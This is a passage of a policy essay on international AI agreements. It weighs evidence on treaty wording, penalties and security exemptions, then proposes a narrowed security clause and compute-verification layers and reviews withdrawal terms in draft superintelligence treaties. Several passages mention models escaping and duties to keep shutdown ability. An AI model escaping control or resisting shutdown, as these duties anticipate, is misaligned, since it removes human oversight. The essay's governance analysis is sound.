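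Negotiators usually save loose wording for the duties that governments find hardest. If governments keep their firm promises more often, the reason may be that those promises were easier. The Paris Principles largely avoid this problem because chance strongly influenced their wording. Fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met for three days in 1991. Four participants wrote the text behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The drafters knew little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, so they worded many features of those offices loosely or left them out. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged in 1993.

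Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had at their founding. The Principles word eight of these firmly and nine loosely, and omit five. Institutions founded before 1991 had 63 percent of the safeguards that later got firm wording and 64 percent of those that got loose wording, so the two groups started out about equally common. In institutions founded afterwards, a firmly worded safeguard had a 74 percent chance of appearing, compared with 55 percent for an omitted one. Loosely worded safeguards were no more likely to appear than omitted ones.

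The table shows the estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard, before and after the Paris meeting.

| Wording | Democracies | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 65% before, 76% after | 65% before, 81% after |
| Loose | 65% before, 64% after | 64% before, 44% after |

The fall from 64 to 44 percent is surprising, since the Principles encouraged those safeguards. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for following the text but feared a strong watchdog, so they adopted the safeguards that outsiders could easily check and cut back on the others. A network of these institutions probably encouraged this by giving "A" grades to members that had all the firmly worded features.

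Politicians also used the loose wording as an argument. When Chile, a democracy with a recent history of dictatorship, was designing its institution, a minister said the Principles did not require the institution to take complaints from individuals. Chile left that power out, even though a UN representative objected that the institution would be the only such body in Latin America without it.

The before-and-after comparison is the weaker half of the study, because it compares different countries and includes only 30 authoritarian states. The study also covers what the founding laws contain, which may differ from how the institutions work. Linos and Pegram warn that their finding on loose wording may not carry over to texts that governments negotiate in the normal way. They also found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China would have created institutions sooner if the firm provisions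 had been looser.

AI agreements that mix firm and loose promises could similarly lead companies to shift effort from the loose promises to the firm ones. The Paris Call contains a firm promise to be able to shut models down, but its promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate". A company with too few safety engineers for both would have a reason to move some of them from testing to shutdown mechanisms.

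Wording may also matter because voters react to it. Linos and Pegram cite a 2013 experiment by Wallace, which found that precise language can influence American public opinion. That might put pressure on an elected government, but only if voters can find out that it broke the rule.

### Do penalties make treaties work better?

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a much broader review that they and their colleagues published in 2022. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Poirier told Nautilus that about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties.

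Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to do better. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference.

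The better results of treaties with penalties are discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and national oversight and has almost no penalties. But states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. If so, those treaties would have done better even without penalties.

The method also limits what the review can show. To combine studies of very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A small effect in a large dataset can score as highly as a large effect in a small one, so the scores do not show how much difference a penalty makes. "No measurable effect" may also mean the studies were too weak to detect one.

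The team planned the comparison of enforcement mechanisms in advance, so the result is less likely to have come from trying many comparisons. Their plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, grouped "naming and shaming" with fines and legal penalties. But the published summary describes enforcement in terms of sanctions and expulsion, so the finding should not be extended to public criticism.

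Some of the harmful effects in the review may come partly from changes in measurement. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including lower human rights ratings and more child labour. Linos and Pegram point to research suggesting that human rights monitors have looked harder for abuse over time and classified more acts as abuse. That could make a country's record seem to worsen after it joins a treaty, though it would not easily explain the increase in child labour.

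Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured them at signature than at later legal stages. They suggest that the negotiations and the attention around them may change behaviour. This gives some hope for texts such as the Paris Call, which has no later legal stage. But a government might also sign when it is already about to change its policy.

### Do exceptions lead to deeper commitments?

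In Rosendorff and Milner's theory, governments promise more if they have a way out. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this idea on world trade. They studied duties on "dumped" imports, the main legal way for a government to suspend a tariff commitment under trade rules. A government needs a domestic procedure to impose these duties, so the researchers compared states that had one with states that did not.

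States with an antidumping procedure, which made it easier to escape their tariff commitments, were more likely to join the World Trade Organization. They also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. This supports the case for including exceptions in agreements.

Kucik and Reinhardt also found that joining the WTO makes states more likely to set up an antidumping procedure, so cause and effect are hard to separate. They corrected for this statistically and the result held, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why states do both. The study measures how much states promised and how low their tariffs were, so it does not show whether states used the exception honestly.

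Later trade data suggest that tightening a rule can lead governments to use its exceptions more. Among 129 WTO members between 1996 and 2011, governments with less room to raise a tariff were less likely to raise it, but more likely to use contingent measures such as antidumping duties. A stricter duty to test AI models might similarly lead governments to claim the security exemption more often.

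The comparison with AI is limited because antidumping duties are public. Kucik and Reinhardt's result therefore supports allowing exceptions that other parties can see and contest, but it provides little evidence about scope exclusions that a state can use in secret.

### Which governments admit to using an exception?

Some human rights treaties let a government suspend certain rights during an emergency, a step called *derogation*. The government must tell an international body which rights it has suspended, why and until when. An AI agreement could contain a similar exception for security emergencies.

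Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, studied which states derogate from three treaties during emergencies. They counted 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007, each a single year in which a state was in an emergency and could have derogated. Derogations were in force in about a fifth of them. Being a stable democracy roughly doubled the odds that a government would derogate, and so did having courts that could rule on the executive's actions.

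Hafner-Burton and her colleagues argue that governments derogate mainly to persuade their own judges and voters that emergency measures are lawful and temporary. A government that can ignore its judges and voters has little reason to file a derogation notice before it locks up its opponents. When such governments did derogate, they tended to do so year after year and to give little information about what they had suspended.

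A count of declared exemptions could therefore make accountable governments look worse than unaccountable ones. Suppose an AI treaty required a notice each time a government deployed an untested model for security reasons. If Norway filed twelve notices and an authoritarian state filed none, the authoritarian state might have deployed no such models, or it might have deployed them without filing.

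The 2011 study shows which states derogate, but not whether derogating limits abuse. Later studies have found mixed results. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, compared rights violations inside and outside derogation periods from 1981 to 2008. Autocracies violated more rights during derogations, including rights the treaty never allows a state to suspend. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. The emergencies themselves may have caused much of the increase in autocracies, so the result does not prove that the legal exception caused it.

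Many states faced the same kind of emergency at once during the COVID-19 pandemic, so their responses can be compared. Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2024), in *Pandemic Pass?*, followed 139 countries for 69 weeks. More than 100 countries worldwide declared emergencies, but only 23 derogated from the main global treaty on civil and political rights. Derogating states had an 86 to 89 percent chance of having no problems with time limits on their emergency measures, compared with about 66 percent for the others.

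The abstract of *Pandemic Pass?* also presents derogating states as less likely to discriminate or violate rights that states may never suspend. The detailed results don't support much of this, since they show no measurable difference on those protected rights and only a small, uncertain one on discrimination. *Pandemic Pass?* also describes its findings as descriptive, not causal. Governments that planned short emergencies may have been more willing to file the paperwork.

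Derogations during the pandemic also complicate the earlier finding about democracies. Guatemala and Peru filed the most, and no Nordic country filed any. In *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), the same three researchers found that states at higher risk of democratic decline were more likely to derogate. But their index of that risk is based on rights violations during the pandemic, so their comparisons of backsliding and abuse are partly circular.

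### New York's hiring law

The best direct evidence on a loosely drafted AI rule comes from New York City's Local Law 144. The law, which took effect in July 2023, restricts automated tools that score or recommend job candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

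Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. An employer can decide that its software is not covered because recruiters only glance at the ranking, and it does not have to publish that decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this freedom "unfettered discretion" and reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

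Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit. That is under 5 percent, but it doesn't mean that the other 95 percent broke the law. The true rate depends on how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, which outsiders cannot see:

| Employers using a covered tool (invented, except the last row's total) | Share that posted an audit |
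|---|---|
| 18 | 100% |
| 60 | 30% |
| 200 | 9% |
| All 391 | 4.6% |

The table assumes that the law covered all 18 employers with audits. The same observations are consistent with the law being a complete success or an almost complete failure.

The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

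State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The breaches were unproven, but the gap suggests that the city's figures were a poor guide to employers' conduct. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble catching violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

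New York had both loose coverage and weak enforcement, so the case cannot show how much each contributed. A stricter definition might have changed little without better inspectors, and under the existing definition even better inspectors would have had to argue with employers about whether a recruiter or the software had made the decision. A posted audit may also reveal less than it seems to, because the rules let auditors decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

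Public bodies can create the same problem. In September 2026, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reported on another state audit, this one of the city government's own AI use. It noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. Agencies may have been reporting more honestly, using more AI, or both.

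### Do AI companies keep voluntary promises?

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The researchers turned each commitment into specific tests and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average score was slightly above half.

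The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Such theft is worrying because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A zero means that the researchers found no qualifying public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about how, since a detailed description could help thieves.

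Wang and colleagues also had to decide what each commitment required, so a company could object that it had kept a vague one in a way not on their list. The scores predate the White House Accord and the Paris Call, so they do not show whether companies are keeping their 2026 promises.

This study and those of New York's employers concern firms. A government can fine a firm or inspect its offices, and customers can leave, but a state can classify the evidence of its own conduct and may face no court. The studies still help show how discretion and secrecy make a promise hard to check, but they cannot be used to estimate how often an army or intelligence service would abuse an exemption.

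### Choice, vagueness and secrecy

States tend to join treaties they can comply with, which can make a treaty's effect on compliance look larger than it is. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for example, can accept a duty not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting this duty improved compliance by up to 27 percentage points. Jana von Stein replied that the governments that accepted it were already more likely to comply, and cut the estimate to 13 points.

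Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's method and argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and restrain them afterwards. They may be right, and even von Stein's lower estimate is substantial. But half of an effect can depend on how researchers adjust for states' choices, so small differences between treaties deserve little trust.

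Negotiators also choose the wording. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong (2012) studied a random sample of agreements and found that those on human rights were more likely to be imprecise than others and contained more reservations. Any difference in compliance between vague human rights treaties and precise trade treaties could therefore come from their subjects rather than their wording.

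Vague duties also distort compliance figures. Suppose ten governments deploy ten frontier models each under a rule that requires them to test every model. Six governments test all ten and the other four test five each, so compliance is 60 percent and 80 of the 100 models are tested. If the rule instead requires tests "where appropriate", all ten governments might test five models each and defend that choice. Compliance would then rise to 100 percent, while the number of tested models would fall to 50.

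Secrecy also biases the evidence, because agencies have the most reason to hide the uses of AI that would alarm people. A researcher who counts only published tests, declared exemptions and known incidents may therefore find good conduct even if the worst conduct is common. Better statistics cannot fix this unless someone has access to the hidden cases.

Most of the treaty findings are vulnerable to at least one of these problems. The apparent benefit of penalties could reflect which treaties states choose to make enforceable. Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct for states' choices, but the exception they studied is public, so we cannot assume their result holds for secret exemptions. The results of the derogation studies depend on which states choose to file notices and how much abuse outsiders can detect.

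Linos and Pegram's comparison of firm and loose wording in new institutions holds up best. Although governments chose whether to create an institution, the main comparison is between safeguards within the same country, and governments had little say in how the Principles worded those safeguards. The researchers also recorded whether each safeguard existed, so a vague duty could not inflate the result. Founding laws are public, so secrecy was not a serious problem. The result is good evidence that governments follow firm wording more than loose wording when outsiders can check compliance. It is still unknown whether firm wording would restrain conduct that outsiders cannot check.

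The other conclusion that survives does not depend on a statistical estimate. If those bound by a rule can decide privately that it doesn't apply to them, as New York's employers can, outsiders can't treat their silence as evidence of either compliance or breach. The same is true of a security agency that uses the exclusion in the EU AI Act without telling anyone.

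## How could an agreement allow for real security needs and still bind?

A government reveals much more when it has to declare, justify and renew an exemption than when it can use one without disclosing it. Drafters who want that openness can borrow mechanisms from treaties on trade, human rights and weapons, though each mechanism has a drawback.

A treaty could combine the earlier invented rule that "parties shall test frontier models before deployment" with the clause *this treaty does not apply to national defence or national security*.

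### Seven ways to narrow the clause

A drafter could start with a closed list of grounds: *a party may deploy an untested model only to defend against an armed attack, or where testing would expose a weakness in its defences*. The EU's founding treaties similarly let governments set aside market rules to protect security interests connected with the arms trade, but only for products on a list that the member governments adopted in April 1958, a few months before the first microchip. Changing the list takes a unanimous vote. A closed list stops governments from inventing new grounds, but it becomes outdated. A government that faces a danger the drafters missed has to break the rule or stretch one of the listed grounds.

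A state that invokes a listed ground might still do more than the danger requires. The usual safeguard is a test of necessity and proportionality: *only as far as strictly necessary, and in proportion to the threat*. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar test for emergencies, which Britain failed in 2004. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain had suspended the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its highest court accepted that an emergency existed but ruled the detention disproportionate, partly because British suspects who posed a similar threat stayed free. The judges could see this difference in treatment without second-guessing any intelligence. But they ruled three years after the detentions began, and a ruling that slow about a frontier model would come after the model was obsolete.

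France kept its exception in the Djibouti case even though it had not given proper reasons. A drafter can prevent this by providing that an exemption takes effect only when the secretariat receives a notice of the duty set aside, the ground and the reasons. A partial precedent is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft lets a state attack a dangerous AI project as a last resort, but the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may delay publication until "security permits", and would presumably decide for itself when that is. Notices also give information to rivals, who may guess from seeing twelve in a month that a new weapon is coming. Keeping the notices confidential and publishing yearly totals would reduce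 this problem but not remove it.

Exemptions can also have an expiry date: *each exemption ends after 90 days unless the party renews it with fresh reasons*. WTO rules generally limit emergency protection against imports to four years, or eight with an extension. In MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's agency may tighten technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. But renewal can become routine. American presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A limit on an exemption's total length would prevent that, but it could end a state's exemption in the middle of a long war.

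Someone with access to the evidence could review each claim to an exemption: *a panel cleared to see classified material shall confirm within thirty days that the conditions are met*. In Britain, a judge must normally approve a minister's warrant to intercept communications before it takes effect. Such reviewers usually hear only the government's side and can be persuaded to approve broad surveillance, as the secret American court was when it accepted the bulk collection of phone records. Under an international agreement, other states would also have to trust reviewers who are citizens of the state under review, because no army would show its targeting model to a rival's citizens.

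An agreement could require compensation from a state that claims an exemption: *for each exemption, inspectors may visit one more civilian data centre of their choice*. States that use the escape clause in trade rules already face a similar penalty, and the threat of retaliation can work. The United States dropped one set of steel tariffs in December 2003 after it had lost a WTO case and the EU had threatened to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American goods. Retaliation in kind would be a poor remedy for AI, because it would leave the world with two untested models instead of one. Extra inspections of civilian sites avoid that problem. They also penalise the use of an exemption (a value above zero for *k* in Rosendorff and Milner's model) without exposing the exempted system, though a state with few secrets in its civilian data centres would lose little.

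The last device is a set of minimum duties that no exemption can lift, such as a party's duty to warn others when it loses control of a model. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights works this way, forbidding governments to torture even in an emergency. States will probably accept only minimum duties that they already intend to keep, and they may break even those if no one monitors them, as Neumayer's findings on autocracies suggest.

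### One exclusion, rewritten

With all seven devices, the security clause might read:

1. A party may deploy a frontier model before testing it only to defend against an armed attack, or where testing would expose a weakness in its defences.
2. It shall depart from the rule only as far as strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat, and shall carry out every part of the test that it safely can.
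3. The exemption begins when the secretariat receives a confidential notice of the model's general purpose, the duty set aside, the ground and the reasons. The secretariat shall publish each party's yearly total.
4. A security-cleared panel shall review the notice within thirty days. The exemption ends after 90 days, or at once if the panel rejects it. The party may renew it, with the panel's approval, for up to two years in all.
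5. For each exemption, inspectors may visit one more civilian data centre of their choice.
6. No exemption affects the duties to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to protect model weights from theft, to be able to shut a model down, and to warn other parties if a model escapes.

The table compares the old exclusion with the new clause in five situations.

| What the government does | Old exclusion | Rewritten clause |
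|---|---|---|
| Puts an untested model into its air defences during a missile attack | Allowed | Allowed after a short notice |
| Lets its intelligence service use an untested model for years because testing is slow | Allowed | Forbidden: slowness is not a listed ground |
| Declares a commercial data centre exempt because the army uses one model trained there | Arguable | Forbidden: the exemption covers single models, not buildings |
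| Lets the tax authority borrow the army's untested model | Arguable | Forbidden: neither ground applies |
| Says nothing when a military model escapes onto the internet | Allowed | Forbidden: the duty to warn remains |

Under the new clause, the army loses very little that it could defend in public. The clause's second ground is its weakest part. Almost any thorough test might expose a weakness, so a lenient panel could restore most of the old exclusion. A government could also provoke an attack and then rely on it to claim the exemption. Drafters could prevent this by adding "that it did not provoke", but reviewers would then have to decide who was to blame for a war.

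Better wording also doesn't help anyone detect a government that deploys an untested model without filing a notice, even though this would now clearly be a breach.

### Checking a site without learning its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for inspecting sites that hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Any party can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another party's territory, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. The host must let the inspectors into the site no later than 108 hours after they arrive in the country, but it can limit what they see inside under rules called *managed access*. It may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain particular chemicals. It can also ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at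 random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

Managed access is possible because inspectors need to answer only a narrow question. They can check whether a building contains nerve agent without learning how the missile next to it works. But no party demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work with a hostile host.

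MIRI's draft adapts the procedure to AI. A majority of a fifteen-member council could order an inspection, with no veto for the great powers. Each country would face at most twenty inspections a year, and both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches would catch someone carrying out chips, but a government could delete a model's weights or copy them elsewhere over a network in much less than a day.

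#### Six layers of verification

Monitoring computing power continuously would leave less time to hide things. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons why computing power suits verification, including that it can be measured and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work.

The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on existing research and eighteen expert interviews. Inspectors must confirm both that a state's *declared* uses of computing power follow the rules and that it has no large *undeclared* uses. Six largely independent methods could help them do this.

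| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and look for discrepancies | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place | Unsolved technical problems |
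| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Sensors could let inspectors check a government's declaration without seeing its secrets, as an invented example shows. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days of capacity over thirty days. The government declares one training run of 200,000 chip-days and a set of safety tests that took 20,000. Power readings suggest that the chips did about 290,000 chip-days of work, so about 70,000 are unexplained. The inspectors know that the declaration is incomplete without seeing the model, its data or its code. To check the declared work, a small set of computers that both sides trust could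 re-run samples of it and report only whether the results match.

The same method could enforce a limit on a security exemption. Suppose the treaty lets each party exempt no more than 10 percent of its computing power. Inspectors could count the chips entering a military data centre and meter its electricity without going inside. They would then know roughly how much computing power the military was using, without learning what it was used for. In the earlier calculation, two large states each declared 90 percent of their computing power exempt and nobody could check. A metered limit would rule that out for every data centre the inspectors know about.

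The plan by Baker and colleagues covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It could catch an illegal training run in a known data centre or show that a state had skipped a required test, but it would not catch an army running a finished copy of a model on a few dozen chips. Inspectors cannot monitor a data centre they have not found, so detecting hidden ones depends on spies and whistleblowers. Inspectors also cannot tell what a model is for by measuring computing. In a talk on MIRI's work, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the researcher Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones. Even if a state passes every check, the rule itself, such as a limit on training computation, may fail to reduce the risk.

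Researchers differ somewhat on how soon verification could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but warn that cheats could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until engineers have done much more work. These views are compatible, because a design can be plausible long before anyone has built it and tried to fool it. A government that signed a strict treaty today would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and its own spies.

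*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different approach, in which states design AI agents to refuse instructions that would breach a named treaty. Such an agent might keep to the treaty even inside a military base closed to inspectors. But an army that controls its agents can retrain them, so other states would still have to verify which version it was using. The idea also fits badly with Trump's June memorandum, which seeks to stop companies from blocking the government's use of AI it depends on.

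### Leaving the agreement

A state that dislikes a narrow exemption may withdraw from the agreement. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys how states can leave earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. The exit terms vary a good deal, but they mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave early. None of the agreements specifies when the treaty as a whole has achieved its purpose and should end.

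| Treaty | Notice | Conditions | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No reason needed; one state's notice ends the treaty for all | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | United States, 2002 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | No reason needed, but only after three years | United States, twice |
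| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Extraordinary events; a state at war stays bound until the war ends | Nobody |

The condition in the nuclear ban treaty is the reverse of a wartime exemption, because it keeps a state bound during a war, when the temptation to leave is greatest. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so the condition has never restrained one.

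For an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members have time to stay ahead of states outside it. He imagines that one such state, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train a larger model at about the time the outsider was ready to start. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

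The calculation assumes that members notice the construction at once and that building times do not get shorter. More importantly, it is based on the departing state's perspective. The remaining states may need much longer notice to prepare, because a departing member, unlike North Korea in 2003, could already have what it needs.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. Finke suggests that an outsider catching up might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can also justify leaving. That argument looks weak because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and negotiators who had read his paper would have foreseen this one.

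He also wants the agreement itself to expire after five years, with a possible two-year extension, unless the parties have agreed by then on the conditions for relaxing its limits. Unlike an expiry date on an exemption, which restores the restrictions, this one ends them if the parties cannot agree. Companies that expect this can spend the last year preparing to race.

#### Draft treaties on advanced AI

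MIRI's treaty draft and the later version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) favour the states that remain over any that withdraw. Both ban all parties from developing superintelligence, whether in civilian or military programmes. A party may leave if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is the old self-judging formula, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable every cluster of chips above a low threshold, which would include every supercomputer. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage and even military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

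The right to leave therefore has little practical value. A state that withdrew to build advanced AI would have to give up the means of building it, though a state willing to defy the treaty would presumably keep its chips. The drafters concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres, but did not include them in the treaty text. Neither army seems likely to accept such a switch.

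The two versions differ on who can change the rules. Under the treaty draft, one party's objection can block an amendment. In the later version, the members of an executive council can amend the agreement by consensus, and other parties can only make recommendations. A smaller state could therefore be bound by a duty it never accepted, with no easy way out.

These drafts differ most from existing AI agreements in how they handle enforcement. In MIRI's treaty draft, a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council can then order more monitoring, require the government to give up hardware or call for sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents dispute settlement, amendment and orderly withdrawal as alternatives to military conflict. But the drafts also authorise "Protective Actions", including attacks on data centres, when a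 state has credible evidence of a dangerous project. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the council reviews them afterwards.

Allowing a state to attack a data centre on evidence that it alone judges credible is itself a very broad security exception. If the council disagrees, it will do so after the data centre has been destroyed. The drafts cite the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right refers to armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it.

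Two other drafts require less than MIRI's and would be easier to sign. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, would commit states to developing the means of enforcing its limits, but would leave the creation of an international enforcement body to later talks. If those talks failed, the treaty would have a familiar weakness, because no one would have the power to enforce the limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes audits of models, security and company governance above a computing threshold, under international oversight.

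### Would the great powers sign?

The main objection to all of these terms is that the United States and China would refuse them. They can already get exclusions without accepting notices, panels and inspectors, as in the Council of Europe convention, so they have little reason to agree to them. Mahmood reports that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing, and Beijing is unlikely to accept strict verification while it is trying to catch up. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also list the loss of the American lead and the leaking of secrets through verification among its possible drawbacks.

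One option is to introduce the duties in stages. An appendix to the agreement by Scher and colleagues describes a hypothetical path, which they do not recommend as such. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles a second-stage measure.

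Governments could also tighten exemptions in stages. A first agreement might keep a broad security exemption but require each party to report how often it used it. Expiry dates and review could come later, once governments had seen that the reports did no harm. But the process could stop at the easy stage, as it did for biological weapons, where states still exchange information voluntarily and there are no inspectors. MIRI's treaty draft advises against smaller steps because, it says, the situation is already out of hand and waiting may not make it clearer.

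Another possible basis for a binding agreement is reciprocity. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on what each government wants most. If both prefer shared restraint to leading alone, the obstacle is fear that the other will cheat, which verification can reduce. If either prefers to lead alone, it will sign only if it expects others to catch and penalize it for cheating. Both cases require verification, reporting and independent audits, and the companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow them.

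Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that uses a reservation to drop a duty generally can't demand that duty from the others. An AI agreement could treat exemptions the same way, so that if the United States claimed an exemption on some ground, China could use that ground too. This would give each government a reason to keep its own claims narrow. It would work only if both governments cared more about having the other's models tested than about keeping their own untested. If it failed, more models would go untested, as with retaliation in kind.

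Starting with shared dangers requires the least trust. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts. The United States and China have already made parallel statements of restraint. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* observes that each side chose restraint for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. It suggests this as a model for later understandings.

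Duties of this kind are shallow in Downs's sense, since each government would mostly do the same without a treaty. They could still be a useful start, because no army benefits from a model it cannot shut down, and a warning about an escaped model is most useful to a country that does not know about it. Governments would therefore probably agree most easily to the minimum duties in the rewritten clause, followed by confidential notices. A security-cleared panel and inspections of data centres would have to wait until both governments saw an uncontrolled model as a greater threat than each other's inspectors.
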